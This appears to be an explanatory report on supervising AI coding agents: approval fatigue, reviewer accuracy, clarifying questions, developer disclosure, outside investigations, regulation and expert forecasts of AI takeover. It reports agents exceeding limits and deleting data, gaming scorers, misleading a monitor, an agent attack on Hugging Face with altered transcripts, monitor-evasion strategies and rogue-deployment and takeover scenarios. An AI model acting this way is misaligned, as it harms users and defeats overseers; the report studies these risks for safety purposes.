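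Auto mode caught almost every command that the testers caught. It missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of those, about 5 percent, which is well below their overall rate. Using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. A human reviewer therefore added very little as a second check, at least one who was already tired of prompts.

Anthropic had an interest in the outcome because it was about to make auto mode the default. The testers also had no codebase of their own to lose, which probably matters a good deal. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed earlier research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Nine studies found it and four did not. Several of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, while the other four all tested experts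 on work like their own. An engineer responsible for a live database would probably do better than 13.6 percent, but nothing in the survey suggests that the engineer would avoid the decline after 50 prompts.

Among real user sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, and those who approve by hand may do so because their work is riskier.

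### Sixty-seven minutes a day

Suppose the employee gets 200 prompts a day and spends 20 seconds on each. That takes 4,000 seconds, or about 67 minutes.

Suppose also that one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, so that one arrives every five working days. If the employee performs like the testers, catching 17 percent of dangerous commands in the first 50 prompts of the day and 5 percent after that, the average is 8 percent. The employee would stop one dangerous command roughly every 62 working days, after spending about 70 hours on prompts, and would approve the other eleven or so that arrived in that period.

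Reading more carefully is unrealistic at this volume. At two minutes each, 200 prompts would take six hours and 40 minutes, so the employee might as well repair the program without an agent.

Requiring approval for every action can lead users to stop reviewing actions at all, without anyone having decided that this is safe. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands skip the approval prompt. Most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

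### What experienced users do instead

People who use agents a lot tend to move from approving to watching. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and those with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40 percent. Interruptions rose too, from 5 percent of turns among users with about ten sessions to around 9 percent among experienced ones. (A turn is a stretch of work between one message from the user and the next.)

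Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, but experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. Users seem to interrupt mainly to steer the work. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent). Stopping a dangerous action isn't among the common reasons listed, though some of the corrections may have done that.

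Human supervision helps correct agents' mistakes. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which an agent departed from what the developer wanted. In 91 percent of the episodes where the log showed a fix, the fix came only after the developer objected. This figure is inflated because the study counted only episodes in which the developer pushed back, leaving out problems that agents noticed and fixed themselves. About 90 percent of the episodes took extra effort or reduced trust but did no irreversible damage.

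Watching an agent work is a weak safeguard. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to interrupt it. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, which a person can follow, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns ran for more than 45 minutes. People may not watch for that long. One participant in the study *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) described scrolling through YouTube while Codex worked in the background.

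Human involvement also falls as the work gets harder. On Anthropic's platform for outside developers, 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67 percent on complex ones such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper limits, because the Claude model that classified the calls sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none.

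### Reviewing the finished work

A reviewer who checks an agent's work after it finishes has time to think and can see the whole job at once. In their main experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues tested how well people use these advantages. Each of 36 participants completed six Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement in the other two. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

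Participants fixed these silent defects in 10 of 36 tasks (28 percent) in the first round. After seeing how their solutions had performed, they fixed 18 of 35 (51 percent) in the second. Their confidence hardly changed. In 79 percent of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a company can't rely on reviewers to say when they are unsure.

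Successful tasks took 10.8 minutes on average and unsuccessful ones 5.8. Some of the difference is repair time, but people who caught a defect also spent a larger share of the task not typing, which fits with reading and thinking. Python beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, and advanced Python programmers fixed 57 percent. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

A visible failure made people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the effect is real, it is a problem for reviewers of good agents, who will usually see a long run of correct work before each mistake, whereas two-thirds of the tasks in this experiment contained a defect.

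A better display of an agent's work doesn't necessarily make human review more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, one participant believed a log entry saying the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, but the cart held two. The researchers then designed an interface that shows the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, people found errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error.

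Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. Anthropic's offline monitor made a similar mistake when it accepted Mythos 5's argument that it was in a simulated environment. Both human and automated reviewers do better to check the agent's results than its account of how it reached them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when correcting it took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Most approval prompts also make refusing more work than accepting, since accepting takes one click and refusing means working out what to do next.

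### Asking people only about what matters

These results instead support letting automatic checks handle routine actions and having a person decide only on irreversible or unusual ones. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, lists sensitive data, irreversible actions and low confidence by the agent as typical triggers for handing a decision to a person.

The main advantage of requiring approval only for irreversible actions is that people would have far fewer prompts to review. If 0.8 percent of actions are irreversible, as Anthropic estimated for its customers' agents, the employee with 200 prompts a day would have fewer than two left. They could spend ten minutes on each, thirty times as long as before, and still finish in about a quarter of an hour.

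People also seem to think harder about larger, less frequent requests for approval. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. This shows that users don't approve plans automatically, but not that they would catch a dangerous one, since they may reject a plan for reasons of taste.

Anthropic argues from its data that regulators should not require human approval of every action, because this would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". That view might be expected from a company that develops agents, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) goes further and says that approving each action is inherently impossible when an agent plans and acts over a long task.

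The coding agent Cursor already has a mode that escalates actions to the user based on risk. A classifier reviews the actions that fixed rules and the sandbox don't settle, and blocks about 4 percent of them. The agent can often find a safer way after a block, so it interrupts the user in only about 7 percent of conversations in this mode.

### When the system picks the wrong actions

Someone or something has to choose which actions need a person's approval, and that choice can be wrong. If the system misclassifies a dangerous action as routine, even an attentive reviewer can't reject it, because they never see it.

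*SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) tested models on 106 workplace scenarios written from public incidents, each stopping just before an action takes effect. The model sees the request, the proposed action and the evidence, then either allows the action or holds it for human review. Across 30 combinations of model and settings, the models wrongly held 28.1 percent of authorised actions and wrongly allowed 1.0 percent of unsafe ones.

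One pair of scenarios suggests why they held so often. In the first, an agent is about to send debt notices to 12,400 people using a method that a legal review has found unlawful. All 30 combinations held the notices. In the second, an agent is about to send one notice to one person, and signed records confirm the debt, the legal basis and the procedure. Of the 30 combinations, 24 still held the notice. The models apparently reacted to the resemblance to a known scandal rather than to the evidence. Frequent needless holds would bring back approval fatigue, because the reviewer would again approve nearly everything.

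The 1.0 percent depends on favourable conditions. The model had sufficient evidence laid out in front of it, and many of the underlying incidents are famous. In the stress test that left the agent's authority unclear, auto mode let through 81 percent of the unauthorised actions. A classifier can be too strict when the documentation is in order and much too lenient when there is none, so making it more cautious overall wouldn't fix both faults.

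The objection is a good argument against leaving the whole choice to a model. Fixed rules that need little judgement can decide some cases, such as holding every payment above a set amount or every deletion in a live database. For the rest, people can check a sample of what the system let through. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends comparing human verdicts with the monitor's decisions at each level of risk, and recalibrating after any material change to the agents or their tools.

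The argument for going back to approving every action is weaker. Users who write broad rules to silence the prompts are also choosing which actions to escalate, and their rules are less carefully designed than a tested classifier. Human reviewers need testing too. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control and requires companies to directly evaluate its timing, its effectiveness and the ways it fails. A company could do this as Anthropic did, by occasionally planting a prompt that its reviewers should refuse.

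### Do agents stop and ask?

An agent could make supervision easier by recognising when it needs a person. In half a million sessions that Anthropic studied, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. In a sample of its stops, 35 percent were to offer a choice between approaches and 11 percent were to get approval for an action. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not have stopped at the right moments. Usage data can't show whether it did, because they don't include the questions it should have asked but didn't.

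In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) deliberately removed three to five necessary facts from each of 300 coding and database tasks. Most of the gaps become apparent only after the agent starts work. The agent can ask a simulated colleague, who answers if the question is about one of the missing facts. Models had up to three attempts at each task.

| Model | Database tasks solved with all the facts | Solved when it had to ask | Share of gaps it asked about |
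|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% |

No model solved more than 10 percent of the coding tasks when it had to ask for missing information. The scoring is strict, since one unnoticed gap fails the whole task. In a task with four gaps, an agent that notices each one 61 percent of the time would notice them all in a single attempt only about 14 percent of the time. The models tested are also several generations old.

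Newer models still ask for clarification too rarely. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in four harnesses over 20,160 runs. When the instructions were incomplete or ambiguous, agents asked for clarification in 8.5 to 10.7 percent of runs in three of the harnesses and 26.6 percent in the fourth. The harness made more difference than the model.

The agents' failure to ask about their limits is more worrying than how seldom they asked questions. When the instructions left out the limits on what they could do, agents finished 77.5 percent of tasks, about the same as with full instructions, but stayed within the intended limits in only 4.7 percent of runs. An agent can't follow a rule it hasn't been given, so the fair test is whether it asked. Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers to every question the agents did ask would have raised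 compliance only to 9.4 percent. A missing goal prompts a question because it stops the work, but an agent can keep working without knowing what is prohibited. The researchers advise users to state the permitted actions and data before anything else.

Vague instructions had similar effects on routine operations work. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, switched off approval prompts and gave Claude Code, Codex and another agent requests such as to remove "the old one" when several items fitted the description. Depending on the combination of agent and model, 55.8 to 67.8 percent of the runs in which the agent acted affected the wrong thing or went further than necessary. The agents were barely more hesitant when there were signs that the system was shared or live.

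These results look opposite to Serdar and Mertayak's because the models had different jobs. A model that only judges an action, with the evidence in front of it, tends to hold back too many actions. An agent in the middle of a task must first notice that there is a decision to make, and it tends to carry on. That is a good reason to give the decision to a separate check rather than to the agent doing the work.

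Developers can train agents to ask at the right time. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a small model for asking relevant questions and covering the missing information, and it asked better questions and solved more tasks, including in a field it had not trained on. Training can also discourage questions, as when Anthropic penalised Mythos 5 for unnecessary clarifying questions. Users notice a needless question immediately, but they may never find out that the agent should have asked one.

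## What must developers disclose and prove?

A company can test its own reviewers by planting a dangerous prompt, but it can't see how a developer trained a model or how often the developer's monitors fail. For that information, it depends on what the developer publishes, what outside investigators find, and what regulators can force the developer to disclose.

### What the makers of 30 agents publish

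Staufer and colleagues chose the 30 agents in the 2025 AI Agent Index from 95 candidates. An agent qualified if it could pursue a broad goal with little supervision, the public could use it for general work without programming skills, and it was prominent. An agent counted as prominent if it drew heavy public interest, or if its developer was worth at least $1 billion or had joined certain industry safety or transparency initiatives.

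Seven of the researchers then recorded 45 pieces of information about each agent, 1,350 in all, from its developer's legal identity to the actions that need a user's approval. Each researcher covered the same topics for every agent, and another checked the entries. The researchers ran no tests of their own.

Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, which makes 240 entries across the 30 agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of them. Only four agents had their own safety report: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A case study in the same paper counts only two, so the definition is a little loose. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 agents. Claude, ChatGPT and Codex had documented outside testing, and the researchers found no information about outside testing for 23 agents.

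The figures are also low for the agents that work most independently. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page identifies 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, and developers disclose safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of them, the ones with their own reports. The page gives no figure for outside testing among the 13, but the number can't be higher than three.

A blank entry doesn't prove that nobody tested the agent, because some companies may test in private. But Staufer and colleagues gave every company four weeks to correct its entries, so a developer with published test results could easily have pointed them out. Only four companies sent substantive comments. The Index describes the situation at the end of 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI have since published long reports with many agent tests, but they were already among the most open companies in the Index.

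### Why a report on the model is not enough

Most of the 30 agents run on a GPT, Claude or Gemini model from another company. The agents' developers can cite that company's safety report, but it covers only part of the product.

Suppose a software firm builds an invoice agent on an OpenAI model. OpenAI has tested the model with its own instructions, tools and monitors. The firm writes new instructions, connects the agent to customers' accounts and decides which payments need approval. The firm may have no live monitor. OpenAI attributes much of its products' safety to its own instructions and harness, so an agent with a different harness may not get that benefit.

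HubSpot's Breeze, a tool for building office agents, divides the work further. According to Staufer and colleagues, OpenAI supplies the models, HubSpot supplies the software around them, and the customer fills in templates and chooses what triggers the agent. Actions require approval by default, but an agent that starts automatically can run without approval. Customers can't inspect the model and may use the agent in ways HubSpot can't foresee. HubSpot had an outside firm test its security but published neither the method nor the results.

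HubSpot also lists certificates for data security and privacy, as is common for business software. These certificates are useful evidence of how a company protects customer records, but they don't show whether its agent will send a record to the wrong person while carrying out a task.

A model report is still a good starting point, because a model that often follows planted instructions will probably be a risk in any harness. The dependence on three model families also lets evaluators concentrate their work. But the builder has to repeat the important tests with the tools and permissions its customers will use, and again when the underlying model changes.

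### What outside investigators could see

Published results come from the developer, which has a stake in them. After the incidents of summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to an outside investigation, but on quite different terms.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days on site, over three visits | Eight weeks, with an option to extend |
| Period | June 26 to July 13, set by OpenAI | Includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents |
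| Staff | Spoke with nine researchers in some depth | Employees may share confidential information |

METR and Redwood worked at OpenAI on seven agreed questions, mainly about what the agents did, how they cooperated and how they reasoned. The original plan was a single two-day visit. OpenAI first selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, and METR pointed out gaps in the data. For the last visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for agents that had used the main message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, which overlapped with the first set. METR then traced a random sample of 100 messages back to their senders and concluded that the agents in its data were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board.

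That check is a good reason to trust METR's account of the attack. The agreement excluded other questions, including how training had produced the behaviour, whether similar incidents had happened before, and how well the safeguards worked. The investigation therefore didn't independently confirm OpenAI's claims on these points, such as that its production safeguards would have flagged the attack. OpenAI had also deactivated the research model that carried out most of the attack, so METR couldn't query it or do the kind of reruns that changed Anthropic's diagnosis of its own incidents.

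OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. It limited verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning to 30, while METR's private version had more than 100. In return, METR could state whether the cuts mattered, and it wrote that none was important to its conclusions except those it noted. This is a useful safeguard because readers can't assess the removed material themselves.

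METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 in free computing credits. It also acknowledges that it needs good relations with the companies and that a report embarrassing OpenAI might discourage others from inviting investigators. METR writes that this pressure affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

Anthropic announced its agreement in September, before METR had reported any findings, so only the terms can be compared with those at OpenAI. The wider range of transcripts should let METR look for a broader pattern of misbehaviour, which was outside its remit at OpenAI. Talking to staff who are allowed to share confidential information could also help it check Anthropic's explanation of how training contributed. But METR may not be allowed to publish everything it learns.

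Both companies chose to give investigators access. The AI Evaluator Forum has proposed a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluators' independence, access and openness. Tech Policy Press' *The EU's real AI leverage* warns that few qualified evaluators exist, so even companies that want a thorough outside check may have trouble getting one.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to identify and reduce the risks those models pose to society. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its yearly sales. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the detailed rules, in force since August 10, on how developers must give the Commission access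 to a model and how the Commission appoints independent experts.

A voluntary code of practice describes how developers can meet these duties. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) reports that most leading Western developers signed it, except Meta.

The AI Act has a second set of duties for systems it classifies as high-risk based on what they do. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* points out that the Act has no separate category for agents. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk, while one that repairs an invoice program normally would not, even if both are equally autonomous.

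The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, override their output and stop them. Lawmakers have postponed these duties until December 2, 2027, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). High-risk AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates has until August 2, 2028.

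Technical standards for compliance aren't finished either. For now, Smith's *AI Agents Under EU Law* advises providers to give agents only the access they need (least privilege) and to require confirmation before irreversible actions.

The duties on model developers leave some questions about agents open. Gardhouse asks in *The EU AI Act is not ready for agents* how far a model's developer has to foresee the agents that others will build with it. The code of practice acknowledges that several agents can cause harm by interacting, even if none does anything harmful alone, but it gives no guidance on preventing this.

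### Does the law cover a test that goes wrong?

The summer's incidents will probably determine how far the AI Act applies inside developers' laboratories. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given documents to the EU's AI Office, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews, as cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The office's requests to leading developers cover outside evaluation, monitoring of how people use models, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

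Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission would confirm only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. The issue may spread to other companies. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a security test.

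The companies' best defence is that the Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before its developer places it on the market. The agents were taking part in tests, and OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage. Lawyers cited by Constantin think the exemption covers such testing.

Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may cover models a company never releases. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, sets out four readings of the Act that would cover models a company uses only internally, and the objections to each. The exemption also excludes testing in real-world conditions. That exclusion fits the escape poorly, even though the escape involved Hugging Face's real servers, because the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory.

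A narrower argument seems stronger. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Some of the agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public, and OpenAI's duty to assess that model's risks doesn't obviously stop when its own staff use it. If so, the Commission has a reasonable case over released models and a much weaker one over the research model. The companies may also object that the incidents happened before the Commission's powers began on August 2, although the duties had already applied for a year.

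The same uncertainty affects reporting. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI disclosed to the AI Office, but may not cover future incidents. If developers have to report only incidents that involve a released model, regulators could miss the earliest warnings, which tend to come from unreleased models.

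### Rules in the United States, Britain and Singapore

In the United States, no federal law sets general safety duties for agents. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive business practices, and Forkast counts at least 13 cases in the FTC's campaign on AI since September 2024, all about misleading marketing. The FTC can therefore pursue a company for exaggerating what its agent does, but none of these cases concerned an agent's own actions.

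California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. They must also send the state summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, so the law covers unreleased models more clearly than the EU's does. But the law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it probably wouldn't qualify under that heading.

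Britain has no general AI law. Its data protection law gives people safeguards against significant decisions that a machine makes alone, including the right to have a person step in. The NCSC's recommendations on prompt injection are only advice.

Singapore published a framework specifically for agents in January 2026. It recommends that companies limit an agent's tools and data, decide in advance which steps need human approval, test the agent before use and monitor it afterwards. The framework is voluntary, but companies remain responsible under existing law for what their agents do.

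| Rule or standard | Binding? | Written for agents? |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Yes, enforceable since August 2026 | No |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | From December 2027 or August 2028 | No |
| California's law on frontier developers | Yes | No |
| British data protection law | Yes | No |
| US federal work on agent standards, begun in February 2026 | No | Yes |
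| Singapore's framework for agents | No | Yes |

None of the binding rules in the table was written with agents in mind, and the documents that do deal with agents are voluntary. A buyer can still make a voluntary standard binding on its supplier by writing it into the contract. For example, the buyer could require a test of the agent itself before any law does.

### Who pays when an agent causes a loss?

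An agent can't pay damages, so the loss falls on a person or a company. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the suggestion that an airline's chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger the chatbot had misinformed. Since January 2026, California has barred companies that develop, modify or use an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. According to AAIF, autonomy doesn't shift responsibility from the company to the agent under the EU's AI Act either.

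It is harder to say which company should pay. In the PocketOS case, Anthropic developed the model, Cursor built the agent, Railway carried out the deletion, and PocketOS left a powerful token where the agent could find it. The rental companies would probably seek compensation from PocketOS first, since they had a contract with it. Whether PocketOS could recover anything from the others would depend on its own contracts, in which software suppliers usually limit their liability. Without a helpful contract, PocketOS would have to show that another company had been careless, and that company would blame PocketOS for leaving the token accessible.

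New EU rules on defective products will help some consumers. They cover software placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and a claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that anyone was careless. Only individuals can claim, which excludes a business in PocketOS's position. Lost data counts only if the claimant didn't use it for work, so someone whose defective agent erased the family photos might have a case. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for AI.

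Every such claim needs evidence. AAIF notes that a company whose agent makes a payment may later have to show which model ran, what data it used, which policy allowed the payment and who could have stopped it. If an agent attacks an outsider's systems, the outsider has none of these records and may not know whose agent it was, as happened to Hugging Face in July.

A digital signature on an agent's web requests would make this easier, because the receiving site could check where the requests came from. Staufer and colleagues found that only ChatGPT Agent, of the 30, signed its requests. Six others presented themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser, so a company harmed by one of them might never find out whom to sue.

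## How do experts judge the gap between capability and safeguards?

Most researchers who have studied the incidents of 2026 think agents' abilities are growing faster than the means of controlling them. They disagree about how dangerous this is and whether ordinary engineering can close the gap.

### What the large panels agree on

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which independent experts wrote to inform governments, finds that AI's abilities have kept improving and that evidence of real harm is growing. According to the report, progress between now and 2030 could slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically.

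*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) draws on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba and several government institutes. The group concludes that capabilities, use and revenues are rising faster than anyone's ability to measure and manage the risks. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents, including familiar ones such as least privilege, human oversight and the ability to interrupt an agent. The evidence behind the principles is uneven, and methods for keeping groups of agents under control are still a research problem.

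The contributors also say that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. The gap therefore includes both safeguards that nobody has invented yet and safeguards that companies could use but don't. Experts who emphasise the first kind tend to be much more worried than those who emphasise the second.

The participants met in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, but the summer's incidents fit both descriptions. A properly closed network would have prevented the incidents at Anthropic. OpenAI's agents, however, got online partly through previously unknown flaws.

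### Means, motive and opportunity

METR's Frontier Risk Report covers February 16 to March 16, 2026, and examines whether agents working inside the companies that developed them could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and shared private information about how they used and monitored those models. METR sorted the evidence into motive (whether agents might try), opportunity (whether the safeguards would let them succeed) and means (what they were able to do).

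An agent can have a motive to take extra resources without wanting power. *Landmark new METR report* (2026), an account of METR's findings by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes a task in which Opus 4.6 had to use an older model, GPT-3.5, through an account that had no credit left. The agent noted that the scorer checked only the output, then searched online for a free model and used that instead. Agents often work with a limited budget of computing power, so an agent with this habit has a reason to take more than it was given. When METR made one programming task hard enough, Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of attempts.

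Agents had the opportunity because they often inherit all the access of the employee they work for, and monitoring did not cover all of it. METR's David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile Claude and found several weaknesses, which the company has been fixing. Some assets had better protection. At Anthropic and OpenAI, two people must approve access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Rein also expected Anthropic to catch a hostile agent within days, or weeks at most. Each action might have only a small chance of setting off an alarm, but an agent needs many actions to achieve anything, so the chances add up, as small errors do on a long task.

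The agents were weakest on means. They could take about as much computing power as their user had, run agents on it and hide this from casual oversight. But their attempts to disguise commands made the commands more conspicuous, and they drew attention by checking whether their sabotage had worked. Rein wrote 32 strategies for evading Anthropic's monitoring, 16 of which would work, and the company's best internal models did little better than chance at picking those out.

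METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. The main obstacle was the agents' poor judgement. Developers are trying hard to improve that judgement, so nobody can rely on this weakness as a safeguard for long. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

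The study's terms were generous to the companies that took part. Any of them could have withdrawn without METR disclosing it, and METR left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. METR is therefore more likely to have understated the problems than exaggerated them.

### What METR has found since July

METR tentatively planned to repeat the study in late 2026. Its publications since July have been narrower, so the spring assessment is still the latest to cover all four companies.

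The Hugging Face investigation in August partly confirmed the spring findings. The agents were again trying to get a better score, but they were far better organised than the clumsy saboteurs METR had described. They were not a rogue deployment in METR's sense, because OpenAI had started all of them itself.

METR has also reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it. METR had much wider access for its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agrees with Anthropic that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed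 the company's early warning threshold. That threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research, so the review doesn't settle whether agents could now keep a rogue deployment going.

### Cotra's warning

Ajeya Cotra helped lead the spring study and was one of the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Her personal view, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), is much bleaker than anything METR has published. She writes that, compared with earlier cases of reward hacking, the attack seems "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

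She notes that six months before the attack, a typical case of reward hacking involved one agent editing a test or opening an answer file. In July, more than 1,000 agents ran joint research projects that outlasted any individual agent. If scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness all grew by as much again, she thinks agents might try very hard to keep a hidden deployment running inside an AI company. She expects the most advanced agents to be capable of this by about the end of February 2027.

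She sees a plausible path from there to takeover. The hidden agents would recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring. The company would hand the agents more and more of its work until they controlled the development of future AI. By then governments and armies might depend on those systems.

Two data points are weak evidence of a trend, and the 50 percent figure is a subjective estimate. The conclusion also depends heavily on how likely each step is. If a takeover needs four steps and each has a 50 percent chance once the previous one has happened, the chance of all four is 6 percent. At 80 percent per step, it is 41 percent. People who fully agree about what happened in July can therefore reach very different estimates of the chance of a takeover.

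The investigators also found that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". Cotra replies that the agents could easily have deceived people if they had been trying to fool them instead of the automatic scorer. The agents' techniques altered transcripts that people might read, which supports her claim about ability, but the evidence that agents would want to deceive people is much weaker.

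The agents' willingness to fail for the group is a better reason for concern. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 471* (Clark, 2026) that this selflessness makes them "a scary foe to fight against". The selflessness also weakens Rein's reassurance that a hostile agent would soon be caught. His argument works well for a single agent, but a group can continue after losing a member, as the agents in July did when they passed their work to one another.

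### Christiano's forecast

Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training models on human feedback and now heads the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. In a November lecture quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), Christiano says he thinks the risk over the next year is closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and significantly above 10 percent if developers go at full speed. This is consistent with his figures for the longer period, because a risk of 21 percent a year would add up to about 50 percent over three years.

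Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, developers will build superintelligence (AI much better than people at almost everything) within a year. He thinks it quite likely that they would lose control of it at some point. He argues that slowing down at that stage would have serious downsides, because the developers' security is too weak to keep others from stealing the systems or the methods for building them. He also thinks no single current approach to alignment has better than even odds of working on such a system.

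If a takeover requires superintelligence, his full-speed figures imply that the chance of one is well above 30 percent once superintelligence exists. Someone who thinks one in three is much too high for the coming year can reject his total without having any more confidence in today's safeguards. His forecast is mainly about systems that don't exist yet, so it is little help in estimating how often a coding agent will delete the wrong folder.

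### The employees' letter

On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324 signatures, including one from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

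The letter asks for the option of a slowdown, which is much easier to sign than a demand for one. It is still notable evidence because these employees have seen models that outsiders have not. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also said that developers may have to pace themselves to give society time to adapt. He says in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

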